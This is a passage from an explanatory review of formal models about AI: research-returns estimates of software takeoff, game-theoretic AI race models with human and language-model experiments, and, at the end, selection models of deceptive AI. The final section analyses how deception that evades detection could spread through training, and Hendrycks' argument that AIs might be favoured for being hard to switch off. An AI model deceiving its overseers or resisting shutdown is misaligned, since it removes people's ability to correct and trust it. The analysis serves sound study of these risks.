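Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't affect the slope if the ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The categories may not match The Information's, but nine to one is far from one to three. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on σ inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are both in that group, so the judgment also applies to their own work.

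### Estimating the returns ratio

If σ is above 1, the question comes down to r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare several ways of estimating it. The simplest is to divide one growth rate by another. In the research equation, the percentage growth of A is proportional to Iᶫ/Aᵝ, where I is research input and the power on I is λ. If A grows at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, which gives

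r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency)/(growth rate of research input)

Erdil and colleagues' best-documented example, the open-source chess program Stockfish, shows that this shortcut can go badly wrong. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and they used the number of test games completed each day on its developers' shared platform as a proxy for research input. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and input by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to the same data gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83.

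The shortcut assumes steady exponential growth, but progress on Stockfish was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when developers added a small neural network. If AI took over the research, an r of 2.4 would mean strong acceleration, whereas at 0.83 each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. The standard error of the better estimate is 0.15, so an r slightly above 1 is still quite possible.

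Other fields have much less data. For the four in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They counted the authors who published on each subject and combined these counts with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the parameters.

| Field | How long efficiency took to double | r, median | r, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
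| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the intervals assume that the research equation and the measures of input are right.

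Measuring input is a particular problem for claims about takeoff. Counts of authors leave out the growth in computing power for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues mention as a possible second cause of software progress. If it was a cause, crediting all the progress to researchers makes r too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. The Stockfish estimate has a related weakness. It measures input by the number of tests, which use computing power, so it may reflect the returns to experiments more than the returns to thinking.

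Even with a good estimate of r, we would know only whether progress accelerates, because how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 5% less time than the last. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, r would still be 1.25, but each doubling would take about 13% less time than the last.

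It is often impossible to estimate λ and β separately. In American productivity data, research input and output rise so closely together that Erdil and colleagues estimate 67 years of data contain about as much information for this purpose as three independent years. The data don't rule out that research input had no effect at all.

*GATE* allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on the default, r runs from about 0.4 to 4, so progress in the model can either slow down or speed up.

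### From r to the size of an explosion

Davidson and Houlden used r in their 2025 estimate of how fast and how large a software explosion could be. Forethought's earlier report, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, had argued from evidence on software progress that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI can do all AI research and keeps computing power fixed. Each run draws three numbers at random: the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32 times; r, from 0.4 to 3.6; and the distance to the limits of software efficiency, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

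They estimated that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

This model doesn't build in acceleration, since its range for r extends well below 1. It doesn't build in a singularity either, because r falls as software approaches its limits. But the probabilities depend heavily on the range. Davidson and Houlden drew r evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 58% of the draws were above 1 before the simulation ran. A range of 0.2 to 1.8, which is equally wide on that scale, would have put 27% of them above 1. Their results are best read as the implications of their judgement about r.

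*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors as linked. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips support more software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector could do so alone.

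A small example with two sectors shows how. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7%. Each sector on its own would slow down, because both figures are below 1. Now suppose each sector also helps the other, so that a 1% improvement in one speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%. Written as a matrix, these figures are

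| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Speed of hardware progress | +0.3% | +0.7% |

The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the linked sectors reinforce each other overall. Here it is about 1.05, so progress accelerates. If the links were 0.2% instead of 0.3%, it would be 0.96 and progress would slow down.

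An estimate of r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion once chips and the economy can respond. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that software research was fully automated but only 5% of other research was, and the model reached a singularity within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks as long as tasks were automated fast enough, so the speed of automation also helps decide whether takeoff accelerates.

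The six-year date needs caution because a literal singularity requires feedback loops to become arbitrarily short, and chip factories take years to build. The wider model is also harder to calibrate, because Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities to estimate when the economic loops are included. One of these is how much a gain in AI capability raises economic output, and they found little direct evidence on it.

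### The newest estimate

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for AI companies themselves. They avoided choosing a production function by multiplying three measurable quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency)

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the return to research, multiplied by the effect of AI progress on research effort, is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return by dividing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1, so the threshold is reached when doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate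 from engineers' reports of how much AI helps that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half, which is not yet enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

This is the most relevant calculation so far, because it concerns AI research instead of chess or linear programming. But its answer is sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated gain of 9%. At 2.5 times, the threshold rises to 18%.

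Substituting the highest figure would be unfair, because inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A change like this also makes the shortcut of dividing growth rates unreliable, because it assumes steady growth. For Stockfish, the shortcut was wrong by a factor of three.

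Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain per point, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor that earlier studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half. Companies don't publish this share, and it would help a great deal if each of them did.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. This measures how much faster research has become, but the calculation still requires an estimate of how much speed each further gain in capability will add.

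### Finite data and the choice of scale

Even precise values of r and σ would describe only the measured range. As Ord points out, terms such as "singular growth" classify a curve by how it approaches infinity. Data can therefore show that progress has accelerated, and perhaps that the causes are still in place, but they can't confirm a singularity.

The same caution applies to claims that there will be no explosion. The conditions on σ describe the long run, as AI labour grows without limit. With σ at 0.9, explosive growth is impossible unless β is negative. But in the example above, research effort can grow 512-fold before it reaches its ceiling, which would be enough to transform AI research.

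Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the choice of scale. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the right one.

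Estimates of r depend on the scale used to measure A. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's ratings into efficiency using the rule that doubling its computing time adds 99 points. If doubling added 50 points, r would be about 1.65 instead of 0.83. For takeoff, A needs to be measured on a scale where doubling it doubles the amount of AI research labour, because only then does r = 1 mark the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

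A singularity can remain after some changes of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, although growth faster than exponential on one scale may not be on the other. But Ord also describes singularities that come entirely from the scale. For example, engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If an AI system's failure rate falls in a straight line from 10% of tasks to zero over a year, its mean time between failures goes to infinity at the end of that year.

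| Time in years | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |

The last column exactly follows the power law with p = 2, so someone who fitted that equation would correctly predict a singularity after one year. But on that date, the system only stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, and a system with an infinite horizon could still be far less capable than other systems.

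A scale can also be too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter for the economy. The first could accelerate without the second, for instance if AI became very good at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other work. Even a correct estimate that software efficiency will accelerate would then be a poor guide to AI's effects on the world.

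### What counts as an anchor

A measurement should be treated as empirical support for a model only if it bears on the parameter that decides whether takeoff accelerates, comes from the range in which the model is used, and could have contradicted the claim.

Much well-sourced data does not help determine whether progress accelerates. For example, researchers have repeatedly measured the growth of algorithmic efficiency, but rapid growth alone is compatible with any value of r. To estimate r, they also need to know how fast research inputs grew.

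The hardest requirement to meet is measuring parameters over the range that takeoff models cover, because those models describe conditions that don't exist yet. Standard models assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research speeds up only if people can divide it into useful tasks, work on them simultaneously and recombine the results. With λ at 0.4, the standard models imply that going from 1,000 researchers to a million makes progress about 16 times as fast. The evidence for λ comes from much smaller changes in human workforces; staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- or threefold a year.

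The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues could have given an unwelcome answer, since it could have put AI companies on either side of the threshold. The frontier-experiments regression was less likely to give one, because its central input was an assumption and much of its good fit was automatic. It is therefore weak evidence for the reassuring claim that a shortage of chips will prevent an explosion. A single measured speed-up is no better as evidence for the alarming claim that progress will compound.

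Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that could meet all three criteria for σ. A company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measure how much progress each team made. Using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

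We would probably learn little about σ from the survey, even if the managers answered perfectly. In the first table of this section, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that a manager could easily miss when guessing. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and thirtyfold if σ is 2. A company can't hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on the same experimental budget.

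## Checking payoffs and available actions in models of AI races

In models of AI races, developers respond to their rivals, whereas models of takeoff treat AI research as a single process that nobody steers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that competition between the United States and China to build superintelligence could erode safety practices and regulation until people lose control of AI. To turn this worry into a model, a modeler has to put a number on every payoff and list the actions open to each developer, and either step can build in a conclusion.

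### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. Only the winner can cause a disaster, but every team suffers from it.

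A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se. But its AI also becomes riskier, which matters only if it wins, so the average cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

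s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety.

The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1 in this case and two others.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
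| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information adds danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it sets its safety according to its lead over the second-strongest, so it takes fewer precautions when that lead is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always the safest of the three cases, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

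Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. When teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

### What the cost of safety decides

Some parameter values bring the risk down to zero, so this model does not make disaster inevitable. The minus sign in c − s is more restrictive, because it means that precautions always slow a team down.

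To see how much depends on this, replace the score with c − ks, where k is the speed that a completely safe team gives up. The original model has k = 1. Dividing the new score by k gives c/k − s, which is the original score with a different range of capabilities. When nobody knows any capabilities, the risk becomes

1 − μ/(ken)

or zero if this is negative. Making precautions cheaper therefore has the same effect as making capability more important, which the original model allows. But no value of μ corresponds to a k of zero or less. If precautions cost no speed, or help a team finish, every team chooses complete safety whatever it knows. The number of teams, their enmity and their information then make no difference to the risk.

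The results about competition, enmity and information therefore all depend on safety slowing development. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. That is probably true of some precautions and false of others. Testing that catches faults early may save time, whereas waiting six months to study a finished system does not. A company could estimate k for each precaution by recording how long the precaution delayed a release and how much repair work it prevented afterward.

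### A two-player example

A smaller game makes it easier to change one assumption at a time. Suppose a firm that cuts corners gains 2 whatever its rival does, and loses 10 with probability p. Its average net gain from cutting corners is then 2 − 10p, which is positive exactly when p is below 0.2.

This is not yet a dilemma. If p is 0.1 and both firms cut corners, each gains 1, so both are better off than if they had been careful. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. To get a dilemma, cutting corners has to hurt the rival. Suppose the gain of 2 comes from customers who leave the rival. One firm's average payoffs are then:

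| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0 | −2 |
| Cut corners | 2 − 10p | −10p |

At p = 0.1, the bottom row is 1 and −1. Cutting corners is better in both columns, so both firms do it and get −1, although each would get 0 if both were careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. At p = 0.3, the bottom row is −1 and −3, so being careful is better in both columns.

Changing p can therefore remove the dilemma, but it can't produce a game in which a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does, because the model assumes that cutting corners gains 2 "whatever the rival does". The best-known game of that kind is the *stag hunt*, in which each firm prefers to be careful if its rival is careful and to cut corners if its rival cuts corners. It has one safe equilibrium and one unsafe one, and firms that trust each other can stay in the safe one without anyone forcing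 them to.

The next table keeps p at 0.1 and changes the other assumptions separately. The numbers are one firm's payoffs.

| Change | Both careful | Only this firm cuts corners | Only its rival does | Both do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Precautions make a firm's product worth 1.5 more | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | Being careful is always better |
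| They do so only if both firms are careful | 1.5 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| Each firm's accident also costs its rival 10 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Careful firms catch a rival in time with probability 0.75, and then cut corners too | 0 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 | Stag hunt |

*Safety improves the product.* If precautions add v to the value of a firm's product, the firm gains by cutting corners only when p is below (2 − v)/10, and never when v is above 2. The third row might apply if one firm's accident made customers distrust the whole industry.

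*The loss is shared.* If each firm's accident also causes its rival a loss of 10, both firms have more to lose, but cutting corners still adds only 10p to a firm's own expected losses. The threshold therefore stays at 0.2, and the outcome gets worse. If the firms instead split a single loss of 10, each bears only half the loss from its own accidents, so cutting corners is worthwhile up to p = 0.4.

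A shared loss can create a safe equilibrium if there can be only one disaster, which the winner of the race causes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay from 2026, analyses such a game between two sides that can build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and a disaster, which has probability q if anyone builds, costs both sides D. If both pause, nothing happens. Against a rival that has paused, building is worth

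(1 − q)W − qD

which is negative if q is above W/(W + D). Against a rival that builds, pausing doesn't reduce the risk at all, so building is better. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. With W = 2 and D = 10, the threshold is about 17%.

The essay responds to a claim that deterring anyone from building would require a probability of doom well above 50%. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Deterrence also requires both sides to believe that the risk exceeds their threshold. If one side thinks the risk is 1%, it will build anyway, and the other's best reply is to build too. The outcome therefore depends on the more optimistic side's estimate of q, which may be far from the true risk.

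Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race between the United States and China and reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a loss that falls on the whole world cancels out of each side's decision to race, so the race stops only if the loss becomes private. In the forum essay's game, the loss cancels out only against a rival that will build regardless, so a modeller who considers only such rivals will miss the safe equilibrium.

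*Firms can verify each other.* Suppose that when one firm cuts corners, its careful rival has probability d of finding out before losing any customers, and cuts corners too if it does. Cutting corners against such a rival is worth 2(1 − d) − 10p, which is negative if d is above 1 − 5p. At p = 0.1, firms have to catch at least half of all violations in time. At p = 0.05, they have to catch three quarters. Verification makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the unsafe equilibrium still exists.

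Changing the prize can also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models an agreement to share the winner's profits, which reduces what a firm loses by coming second. In the two-player example, giving the rival half of the gain would lower the threshold for cutting corners from 0.2 to 0.1.

### When unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate an equilibrium. This copying rule is a noisy variant of replicator dynamics, a standard description of how successful behaviour spreads.

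Pairs of simulated developers race through W rounds of work. Both earn money along the way, and whoever finishes first wins a prize, B. A safe developer pays a cost in every round. An unsafe one pays nothing and works m times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

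If the prize is large and close, it dominates the calculation. Two careful developers share it after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish in W/m rounds, so each earns mB/2W per round if it avoids a setback. The population does better when everyone is careful if

p > 1 − 1/m

To find out which behaviour spreads, compare how each does against a half-and-half mix of careful and unsafe rivals. A careful developer shares the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it against an unsafe one, and finishes m times sooner. Careful behaviour has the advantage if

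p > 1 − 1/(3m)

With m = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues recommend regulation between them, where unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful. Below 0.33, unsafe development still spreads, but it earns the population more, so they warn that regulation would do harm. In a race among five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94.

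Being conditionally safe doesn't help in this short race. A conditionally safe developer can verify what its rival is doing only after the first round, when the rival already has a lead that it never gives up.

The warning against regulation depends on how earnings are measured. Han and colleagues measure them per round, so the same prize is worth more if the race finishes sooner. If we measure them per race, two safe developers get B/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)B/2 each. Safe development is then better for the population at any p above zero, and no region remains where regulation does harm. Measuring per round makes sense if the winner can immediately start another race for an equal prize, but not if only one race matters.

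The warning also depends on whom a setback harms. Han and colleagues tested a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also harms a careful rival, and found little change in short races. But an unsafe developer still loses nothing when its rival has a setback. If it lost everything too, it would keep its gains only if both developers avoided a setback, which has probability (1 − p)², and the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.18. The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race.

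The same omission affects their advice for long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize. With their standard costs and no detection, the population earns more if everyone is unsafe when p is below 0.5, but conditionally safe developers can resist unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking between those values. Counting any harm to the public would shrink that range, and enough harm would eliminate it.

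### Why other race models reach different results

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) studies whether AI researchers will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. In the model, researchers work in groups of N, and each one who follows the guidelines gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in it loses a fraction m with probability r.

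A researcher's compliance changes the outcome only if it is decisive, meaning that the group would miss the threshold without it. Complying is therefore worthwhile when c is less than rm multiplied by the probability of being decisive. Suppose half the group must comply, half the population complies, and rm is 0.5. In a group of three, a researcher is decisive half the time, so complying is worthwhile if c is below 0.25. In a group of 20, that probability falls to about 18%, and c must be below 0.09. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small, decentralised groups.

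They call their results "robust under any reasonable sensitivity analysis", and the directions of the effects do hold for every parameter value in the model. But the model doesn't allow c to be negative, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A negative c would mean that following the guidelines brought a net reward, so everyone would have a reason to comply in a group of any size. The advice also assumes that a group's failure harms only that group. It would not apply to a disaster that harmed everyone, because dividing researchers into smaller groups would not confine the harm to one group.

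Race models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a race in which everyone is in danger if unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make the players less reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and smaller firms devote a larger share to speed. Since Polborn worked on both models, the difference comes from the set-up, not the modeller's outlook. Neither result should guide competition policy until someone has shown which set-up is closer to the AI industry.

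In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk that its AI causes a disaster when the number of firms is below a critical number, and raises the risk when it is above. Above that number, firms keep racing although they expect success to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race. Unlike teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, firms in this model can also credibly commit to slower and safer development, and rivals respond by slowing down as well.

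A government could instead help one developer get far ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the race arbitrarily safe, because that developer can take precautions and still win. This agrees with the public-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a wide enough lead makes the winner completely safe. In both models, the leader has to use its advantage for safety.

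### People playing the race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also model how competition between countries can encourage risky deployment or low investment in safety. There has been much less evidence about how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han published some in July 2026, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

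They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked them to act as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, could then lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

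The table shows average earnings if players never change their choice, with the prize set at 100 units. The last column shows how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
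| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' general attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played.

The payoffs may partly explain the first result. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching a rival who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe, so both treatments are stag hunts as long as players can't change their choice. At 10%, Unsafe is always better, and both players earn slightly more if they both choose it than if they both choose Safe, so the game is Deadlock.

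The equilibria change when players can react to each other. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe once and then copies the rival. Against a rival who always plays Safe, that player wins every race by half a step, with a setback risk of only about 10% in a nine-round race even at the highest maximum. Adding this one strategy is enough that always playing Safe is no longer part of an equilibrium in any of the three treatments.

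With these reactions included, Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts less Unsafe play at 90% risk than at 60%. If players reliably copy successful strategies, Unsafe play almost disappears at high risk, which is far from what participants did. A version with much noisier imitation comes closer, but Fernández Domingos and Han chose its settings to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

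The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the earlier data. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe more often, but they were recruited later, and 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

The main findings come from exploratory analyses. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. When the regression allowed for interactions between moves and race position, this odds ratio was 1.9 for participants who had just played Safe. It fell to 1.3, and was not quite significant, in a model that also allowed some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. The opponent's last move plausibly influences participants' choices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

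The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant only when the regression included their first move. When participants had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent had chosen Safe, the estimated effect of position was in the opposite direction. Because earlier moves also affect a player's position, these associations don't show that falling behind causes unsafe choices.

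The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize. A better test would randomly assign some people to develop alone, or to share the prize, while keeping the risk constant. The experiment leaves out harm to others, which is central to most worries about AI races.

### Language models playing the race

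In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (August 2026) put language models into the same game and into versions with up to five players. They first asked the models 41 questions to test whether they understood the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic could change their later choices, and so could labelling the answers differently, although the game stayed the same.

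A language model may choose Unsafe because it miscalculated or because of how the prompt was worded, rather than in response to competition. The seven tested models also differed widely in how they reacted to opponents and to their position in the race, which can't be seen from the overall rates of Unsafe play. Their strategies tended to be more extreme and less varied than people's.

Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. In races with three to five players, the number of competitors affected Unsafe play differently across models, so these simulations can't settle the dispute about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

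## Checking what is selected and what is counted in models of deceptive AI

Han and colleagues modelled developers who copy whoever earns more. Some arguments that training will produce deceptive AI use the same arithmetic, but a behaviour or a type of AI system spreads, rather than a company's policy. If deception earns more reward than honesty, each round of training makes it more common. Other arguments depend instead on the claim that far more of the goals an AI could have lead to deception than to honesty, so training will probably produce a goal that leads to deception. The first conclusion depends on the difference in reward and the second on the proportion of goals that lead to deception, and the modeller supplied both numbers.

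### The difference that decides the outcome

*Replicator dynamics* describes how the shares of competing behaviours change when each grows in proportion to its reward. Let x be the share of deceptive behaviour, and let D and H be the average rewards for deceptive and honest behaviour. After one round, the new share is

x′ = xD / (xD + (1 − x)H)

Dividing this by the new honest share gives a simpler rule for the odds:

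x′/(1 − x′) = (D/H) × x/(1 − x)

Each round multiplies the odds of deceptive to honest behaviour by their relative reward.

Suppose honest behaviour earns a reward of 1. Deceptive behaviour earns 1.05 but loses 1 whenever developers detect it, which happens with probability d. Its average reward and its multiplier are therefore both 1.05 − d.

| Probability of detection | Multiplier for the odds | Deceptive share, starting from 0.1% |
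|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | half after about 140 rounds |
| 3% | 1.02 | half after about 350 rounds |
| 4.9% | 1.001 | half after about 6,900 rounds |
| 5% | 1 | stays at 0.1% |
| 7% | 0.98 | below one in a million after 350 rounds |

Deception takes over if 0.05 − d is positive and dies out if it is negative, and the modeller chose every number in that expression. With a penalty of 2 instead of 1, deception would die out even at 3% detection. The equation allows both outcomes, so the conclusion is built in only if the modeller leaves out the penalty or considers only detection rates below 5%.

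The starting share also matters, because selection can only spread behaviour that already occurs. At 3% detection, a share of one in a billion takes about 1,050 rounds to reach half, and a share of zero never grows. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 post on how training shapes what AI systems aim for, suggests that many current models don't learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them during training.

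### When detection depends on how common deception is

A fixed d means that developers are equally likely to catch deception whether it is rare or common. They might instead tighten their checks as they find more cases, so that d = 0.03 + 0.2x. The multiplier is then 1.02 − 0.2x, which falls to 1 when x reaches 10%. Deception at first spreads almost as fast as it did with detection fixed at 3%, but after 350 rounds its share is about 9% instead of half, and it eventually settles at 10%.

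Detection could also get worse as deception spreads, for example if AI systems check each other's work and the deceptive ones are poor checkers. With d = 0.07 − 0.2x, deception dies out if its share starts below 10% and takes over if it starts above 10%. A developer who measured detection while deception was rare would find a reassuring 7% and miss the possibility that deception could take over from a larger starting share.

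The targets of deception can adapt as well. *When Less is More* (2025) models senders rewarded for misleading receivers, and receivers rewarded for working out the truth. In a model like this, the modeller can't treat the reward for lying as a constant, because it depends on what receivers have learned.

### Selection arguments and the missing sign

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Competition between companies and between militaries would then spread whatever helps an AI system win users and stay in use. Being useful helps, but so does merely appearing useful or being hard to switch off. Hendrycks expects deception to spread because people are less likely to turn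 off a system if they don't realise it is dangerous.

Lewontin's conditions imply that some variants spread faster, but not which ones. Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of any trait. If the trait is 1 for deceptive systems and 0 for honest ones, the part of the equation due to selection is

change in x = x(1 − x)(D − H)/(average reward)

When half the population is deceptive, the deceptive share rises by about half a percentage point per round at 3% detection and falls by the same amount at 7%. The equation holds for any values of D and H, so it doesn't determine the sign of D − H.

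Hendrycks supports the sign with examples, such as cuckoos that lay eggs in other birds' nests and Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. These show that deception can benefit the deceiver when inspection is weak. But regulators eventually caught Volkswagen, so the sign isn't constant even in that example.

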